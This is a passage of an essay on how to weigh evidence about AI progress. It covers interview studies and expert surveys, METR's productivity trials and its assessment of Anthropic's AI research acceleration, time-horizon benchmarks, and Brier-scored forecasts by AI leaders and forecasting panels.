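Field and colleagues describe two smaller studies. In 2024 Owen, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI could do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research and to say what would still hold progress back.

Five people are far too few to estimate what share of researchers believe something. Even if the five had been a random sample and had all agreed, the Wilson interval would run from 57% to 100%. It is easier to find out which opinions exist, and the table shows the chance that at least one person in a random sample holds a given opinion.

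| Number interviewed | If 1 in 5 researchers hold it | If 1 in 20 hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Leibowich and colleagues) | 67% | 23% |
| 8 (Owen) | 83% | 34% |
| 25 (Field and colleagues) | 99.6% | 72% |

Although real samples aren't random and people don't mention everything they think, eight interviews will probably turn up most of the common ideas about what could slow AI research, and 25 will also turn up some unusual ones.

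Interviews also reveal combinations of opinion that a questionnaire might miss. One PhD student in Field's study doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. The same student expected AI to find ways of making the first stage of training significantly more efficient within a year or two. The student could not have expressed both views in a survey whose only question was when AI would automate research, because the answer would be a single date.

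Participants gave reasons on both sides of the question about internal use. In twelve transcripts, they mentioned that releasing a powerful research model would help competitors, and in ten, that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. But in ten, they also mentioned that companies need revenue and investors. One company researcher thought the US government would step in and that "the FBI would raid them". These reasons indicate what to watch when predicting what a company will do. For example, if investors' money became easier to get, the case for releasing the best model would weaken.

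The interviewers often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind. One company researcher relied on METR's time horizons, which they took to be doubling about every four months, and thought reaching a 40-hour horizon might take another five doublings. If the trend continues, that would happen in about twenty months, or roughly the spring of 2027. Stating this condition makes the forecast more useful than a date alone, because if it fails, people can check whether the trend changed or the researcher's reasoning was wrong. Several other participants also mentioned METR's measure, so their expectations may have come from the same chart.

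### Thousands of researchers and two wordings

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts have surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Their *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and offered payment. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction wouldn't be especially tempted to reply.

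About 15% responded, close to the 14% who agreed to Field's interviews. If 80% of the 2,778 respondents had given the same answer to a question, the sampling interval would have been only about three percentage points wide. But a bigger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty about people who didn't respond. With no assumptions about their answers, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, almost the same range as for the 25 interviews.

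The survey's advantage is that its organisers knew whom they had invited, so they could check who hadn't responded. Women were about 66% as likely to respond as researchers in general. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and those who did respond expected advanced AI earlier. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given little thought to the effects of superhuman AI gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or something similar, the same as respondents overall. This is decent evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond.

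The wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the median answers with those of the previous survey.

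| Question | Even chance by, 2022 survey | Even chance by, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |

Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the 69-year gap in 2023 can't come from asking different kinds of people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that respondents in earlier surveys also gave later dates for occupations.

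The gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the survey team making this argument and asks whether researchers expect people to build such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Sarma and colleagues suggest that the forecasts for occupations also depend on businesses adopting the technology, but that question was about when jobs will be automat*able*, which depends only on what machines could do. Perhaps respondents thought of tests that AI keeps passing when they read "every task", and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

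Smaller changes to a question can also affect the answer. Some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by certain years, while others gave the years in which the probability would reach certain levels. According to Sarma and colleagues, the way a question is phrased can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A podcast host usually asks a question in only one way, so neither the host nor the audience can tell how much the guest's answer depended on the phrasing.

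The same survey can also produce several headline dates, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He pooled both wordings and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He could do this because AI Impacts published the anonymised answers, whereas Field and colleagues promised to delete their transcripts.

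However, surveys can take a long time to appear. AI Impacts collected another 1,580 responses in 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the even-chance date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved 13 years earlier, although AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six. The title of the 2024 survey's paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates had moved earlier again. The 2024 answers were therefore probably out of date by the time they appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' recent forecasts had been too slow.

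Even large surveys can leave opposite impressions of what researchers worry about. AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability of extinction and reported a median of 5%. RAI UK summarised what researchers had written in their own words under the heading "Not human extinction". Both results could be right, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still mention misinformation first when asked an open question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way AI Impacts framed its questions, and AI Impacts criticises the other survey's 4% response rate.

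Surveys and interviews work better together. Before each survey, AI Impacts has a few people answer the questions while explaining aloud what they think each one means. It could do the same after the survey with randomly chosen respondents, showing each of them both the question about tasks and the one about occupations. A few dozen short conversations might explain why the forecasts from those two questions are 69 years apart.

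## What practitioners say about current AI, compared with trials and benchmarks

Sholto Douglas quoted engineers who said AI had made them two or five times faster. They were describing the present, so they didn't have to rely much on memory. But to know how much faster they were, they had to know how long the same work would have taken without AI, and people rarely do the same work both ways.

### A trial with 16 developers

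A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison between work done with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports one run for METR with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They described each task before starting it, and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

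Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI spreads easy and hard tasks fairly evenly between the two groups, so AI is the most likely explanation for a difference in average time. If developers chose for themselves, they might use AI on the easy tasks and then credit it with how quickly they finished.

In the trial, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and afterwards they thought it had cut it to 80.

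The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI had slowed them by only 2%, their estimate of a 20% time saving would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

These developers knew their code extremely well, so AI probably had less to contribute. Douglas's engineers reported their largest gains in programming languages new to them, a situation the trial didn't test.

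The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't tell us how the far more capable tools of late 2026 affect people's work. The result still matters for interviews because skilled people misjudged how AI had affected work they had just done. On average, they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

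| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The bigger problem is that more developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. METR thinks the lower pay, down from $150 an hour in the first trial, also deterred some people.

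Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing the city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 5%, even if everyone recorded their hours accurately.

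There were smaller problems as well. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI. Others did unrelated work while an AI agent ran, and then had trouble estimating how long the original task had taken.

METR concluded that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It based the second conclusion partly on conversations with the developers, using self-reports to make up for the shortcomings of a trial designed to avoid relying on them.

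The refusals are also evidence, perhaps better evidence than a number someone gives in an interview, because the developers were turning down money. But they may have refused because AI makes programming more pleasant, whether or not it saves time. One of them wrote, "I really like using AI!"

### What 349 workers reported

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, the largest group, along with 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked about speed and value separately, while interviewers usually treat them as one question.

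For example, suppose a researcher spends four hours on analysis and one hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. Without AI, those tasks would have taken 14 hours instead of five, so the researcher is 2.8 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher wouldn't have made the chart. If the chart is worth about as much as two hours of analysis, the five hours produced as much value as six hours without AI, so the researcher was only 1.2 times as productive.

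Respondents reported a median speed gain of 3 times, but a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR asked. Two of those questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers, but they didn't. A podcast guest who says "three times" might therefore have said "1.4 times" if the question had been worded differently.

METR also asked respondents to estimate the gain in value for March 2025. The median answer was 1.3 times, which METR notes is consistent with other self-reports from the period. Becker's developers, who were working at about that time, had expected AI to make them 1.32 times as fast and afterwards believed it had made them 1.25 times as fast. But the trial found that they worked at only 0.84 times their speed without AI.

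The survey respondents seem to have remembered fairly accurately what people believed in early 2025, but that belief was wrong, at least among the developers METR timed. An email from March 2025 in which a developer estimated a gain of 1.3 times would confirm the developer's memory, but it wouldn't show that the gain was real, because the developer could already have been mistaken when writing it.

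The survey asked about value, while the trial measured time and involved different people, so the trial doesn't show that any particular respondent was wrong. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that both surveyed people and measured the same work in an experiment.

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do. METR weakly favors the explanation that its employees' estimates were more accurate, which is also the explanation that reflects best on METR.

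METR then looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions, and could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them. It could examine public work from only two, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Two others described abilities that METR doubted AI agents had. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had provided too little detail to judge.

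The sample may also have favoured enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When METR asked what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR regards these answers as weak evidence of large gains, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary.

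### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Companies also use such estimates to judge how close a model is to automating AI research, which most of Field's participants ranked among the most severe AI risks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI was much help, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research.

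In August 2026 Anthropic said that its most concrete tests of research skill had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer captured how much the models were improving (Benzinga, 2026). An obvious alternative is to survey the staff. According to METR, the surveys covered fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 people for the later Mythos model, in a poll on the chat program Slack.

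Suppose a company asks 19 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and they all say no. Up to about 15% of the company's researchers might still say yes. In practice the respondents are unlikely to be a random sample, and they may not know what the model can do for other teams.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of one such survey in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and with fewer than 20 people surveyed, that answer was more than 5% of the sample. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

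Polling more people doesn't make an unclear question clearer. After reports of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought this very unlikely.

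Employees could honestly report "four times" while thinking only of code. If coding takes up 40% of someone's week and AI makes it four times faster, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 4 = 0.7 of a week, so they work about 1.4 times as fast overall.

Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's own sense of how fast they work, but it can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the number of lines doesn't measure their quality.

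Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the same figure to argue that coding agents must have at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Lines of code are recorded as the work happens, but using them to estimate how much research has sped up still requires a theory of how the two are related.

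### METR inside Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

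The phrase "less than two" was accurate for 1.97 but would have been just as accurate for 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR had read the private version as part of a much larger investigation. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised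 if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

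METR's conclusions don't all rest on the same kind of evidence. So far as outsiders can tell, they divide up roughly like this:

| Conclusion or claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and redacted evidence |
| Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this | Company data |
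| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | METR's judgement, for reasons that Anthropic redacted |
| AI lets researchers try many more ideas | Staff interviews |
| AI may soon contribute more independently to training models | Partly researchers' reports of "signs of life" |
| Staff do their own work about 12 times faster | Slack polls |

The testimony is most useful for explaining how AI might be speeding up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR's estimate of 80% is therefore the weakest of its main numbers, and METR considers it substantially uncertain.

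In the Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate of two, which is about models rather than people.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, offers a way to connect them. AI progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models and partly from finding better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If only the search for methods speeds up, it has to go three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of that. In a simple version of Cotra's model,

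rate of finding methods = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so going three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra adds an allowance for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about 10, which "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12 in the polls.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because reported gains of 5 or 20 times from Anthropic's staff would also have fitted METR's range. METR considered overall accelerations of 1.3 to 3 times possible. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, these correspond to about 2.6 to 25 times the labour.

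Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can hardly check this conclusion, which is one of the most important in the assessment.

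METR's researchers saw the redacted numbers, but the public has only their testimony about them. That testimony is better evidence than a podcast interview, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and stated where a redaction mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. If so, they probably didn't just see what they expected. However, METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same numbers differently.

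### How far to trust a time horizon

Benchmarks don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed, and they give forecasters a definite number to predict. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon in METR's newest measurements is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

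*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a press report that models could now complete about a work week of human labour. But the tasks in question would take a person 27 hours, about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and the model succeeds on only about half of tasks that long. An engineer who says "it can do a week of my work" may be repeating the headline rather than describing their own experience.

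Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, since it is expensive to have experts spend days on a task just to time them. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much errors in the human times matter. If the times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

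The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, then every model's horizon is too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. This wouldn't hold if the errors were larger on long tasks. For example, METR might have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

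Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A researcher who thought the chart overstated progress during the first increase may have been right.

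### Judgement and ordinary work

METR added some tasks without checkable answers, because much research depends on deciding what is worth doing. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the evaluations. METR found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

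Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". But there are too few of these tasks to establish a reliable trend yet.

OpenAI reported a similar gap in a November 2026 blog post. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. The investor Ramez Naam, whose calculations Faisal describes, used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate time horizons for real work. At an 80% success rate, he got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

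Those figures aren't directly comparable with METR's 27 hours, which is for a 50% success rate. An employee's request may also leave out things that any colleague would know, so some failures may reflect missing information more than missing ability. The employee still has to deal with those failures, and a benchmark with complete instructions wouldn't include them.

An average score can also hide differences between models. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding tasks and 50% on writing tasks, and another scores 70% on both. They tie on an index that weights coding and writing equally, but a programmer could rightly prefer the first and an editor the second.

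Practitioners can add most when a task has no answer key, when models are too capable for the existing tests to measure, or when outsiders can't use the model. METR's staff could tell that a proposed evaluation was useless because they would have had to use it. In such cases practitioners are reporting what happened, whereas the 16 developers had to estimate what would have happened without AI, which none of them could observe.

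An interviewer can use this by asking "Which of last week's tasks did you have to redo?" before asking "How much faster are you?" The Anthropic researcher who described the experiments that people used to skip was likewise describing specific work instead of estimating a speedup. The company could check that account by counting how many experiments each researcher ran before and after the new tools arrived, although it would still have to judge whether the extra ones were worth running.

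## Predictions made in interviews, scored against forecasting records

Colleagues can check an engineer's account of last week's work straight away, but they have to wait until a prediction's date arrives to check it, and by then people often disagree about what the speaker predicted.

### Dates, outcomes and probabilities

A forecast is easy to score if it has a date, an outcome that people can measure, and a probability. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

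score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance would score as follows:

It happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

It doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

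Predictions in interviews often lack at least one of the three ingredients. Nobody seems to have counted how often, but four well-known predictions by the heads of AI companies give some idea.

| Who and when | Prediction | Date | Can anyone measure it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined | By 2030 | No | "~100%" |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI arrives | During President Trump's second term | Not without a definition | "Probably" |
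| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | In two to four years | Partly | "70 or 80 percent" |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI | In five to ten years | Not without a definition | "Maybe" |

Amodei's prediction is the closest to a proper forecast. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview in front of an audience, he also said that these models would be able to do any remote work that people do, which is a demanding and fairly clear test. But he didn't say whether his 70 or 80 percent applied to two years or to four, which could make a big difference to his score.

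### Ninety percent of the code

Later in the same interview, the host asked what AI would do to jobs. Amodei replied that programming was one of the areas where AI was improving fastest, and that a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off. He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of the code.

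Amodei's prediction is more specific than most interview predictions because it includes dates and a percentage. But he didn't say whose code he meant or what counted as code. Journalists interpreted the prediction as broadly as possible. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and its photo caption said AI would be writing all code within a year, omitting Amodei's "may". Six months later, The Information also described the prediction as being about all code.

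About seven months after the interview, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* went through the possible readings. In the table, "merged" code is code that engineers have added to a shared code base.

| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | Verdict after about seven months |
|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | True, but only for a minority of teams |
| Merged code across Anthropic | Missed, at around 50% |
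| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Possibly true, but hard to measure |
| All professional programming | Missed by a wider margin |

The author considered the second reading fair, even charitable, and concluded that the prediction had failed. The 50% figure comes partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so this verdict also depends on testimony. The author had also expected Amodei to be wrong. But Amodei's later statements fit the verdict quite well. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a wide range given that he could look up the number.

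About a month later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. His answer to the follow-up question was more accurate, but the press mostly repeated his first answer.

By January 2026 the claimed share had risen again. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code (Fortune, 2026). He was posting on X about his own product and didn't explain how anyone had measured this. If he was roughly right, Anthropic passed 90% between seven and eleven months after Amodei spoke, which would mean Amodei was wrong about the date but right about the direction, at least inside his own company.

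The Redwood author had to supply a probability to score the prediction. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, which the author translated into a 65% chance of success within six months. The Brier score is 0.42 (0.65²) if the prediction is read as company-wide, and 0.12 if only the best teams count. No outcome could have refuted the prediction about "essentially all" the code in twelve months, because Amodei had only said "may".

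### What forecasters expected in 2022

A single miss can't show whether Amodei forecasts better or worse than other people, because that comparison requires many people to answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had given to four AI results that later occurred.

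| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would be about 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every question a 50% chance.

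This table favors the experts because it contains only things that happened, and whoever expected the most change will always do best on such a list. It is therefore not a reason to listen to experts and ignore superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected more progress in climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general expectation of fast technical progress, which happened to be right about AI.

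Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The whole group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation either. A podcast guest is an individual forecaster, so someone who wants to know next year's benchmark scores should probably extend the trend from the last few years before looking for an interview.

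Forecasters showed a similar pattern in an older tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. An analysis of its AI questions, published by Open Philanthropy, found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones that 352 researchers had forecast in 2016 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. That essay came out soon after ChatGPT, before most of the results that proved the 2022 forecasters wrong, so the timing of the scoring may explain part of the difference.

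### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did rather better when forecasting one year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of the publication AI Digest. Half of them thought machines would beat people at every task by 2030, so they were about as bullish as many podcast guests.

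| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
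| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Survey respondents were close on most benchmarks, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected. The survey had given them a starting revenue figure that was several months old, and many assumed revenue would double or triple, when it grew about 4.8 times in a year. They also expected the public to become far more worried than it did. People who predicted the technology well could still overestimate or underestimate its effects.

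The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The fourth question, about persuasion, had a date, an outcome and a probability, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

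In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of prominent AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Being prominent doesn't seem to have helped the experts much in forecasting FrontierMath scores. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel that August, forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026, which Todd describes as more bullish than most. The AI Digest readers had already correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. By September 2026 the top score was 94%.

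In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes below the experts'.

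METR's later figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so it doesn't show how wrong they were. But if the 80% horizon grew from the May result at the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, doubling about every 3.6 months, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. At half that rate, it would still reach between six and seven hours, roughly what Todd had forecast. An expert who forecast 3.4 hours was in effect expecting progress to almost stop.

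Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts. Asked twice, nine months apart, how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points and experts raised theirs by 0.20. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in 2022, but they now expect models to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

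### A vote share that looked like a probability

Readers can misunderstand the results of even a careful survey. LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the "slow" scenario wasn't slow, because it had AI doing half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, and household robots making coffee. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and the choices could have nudged all respondents towards expecting more progress.

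Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's authors, replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" included anything slower. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This reasonably answers the complaint about missing options, but the choice of scenarios could still have nudged panelists' answers. To test this, LEAP could give half of the panel a slower bottom scenario and compare the answers.

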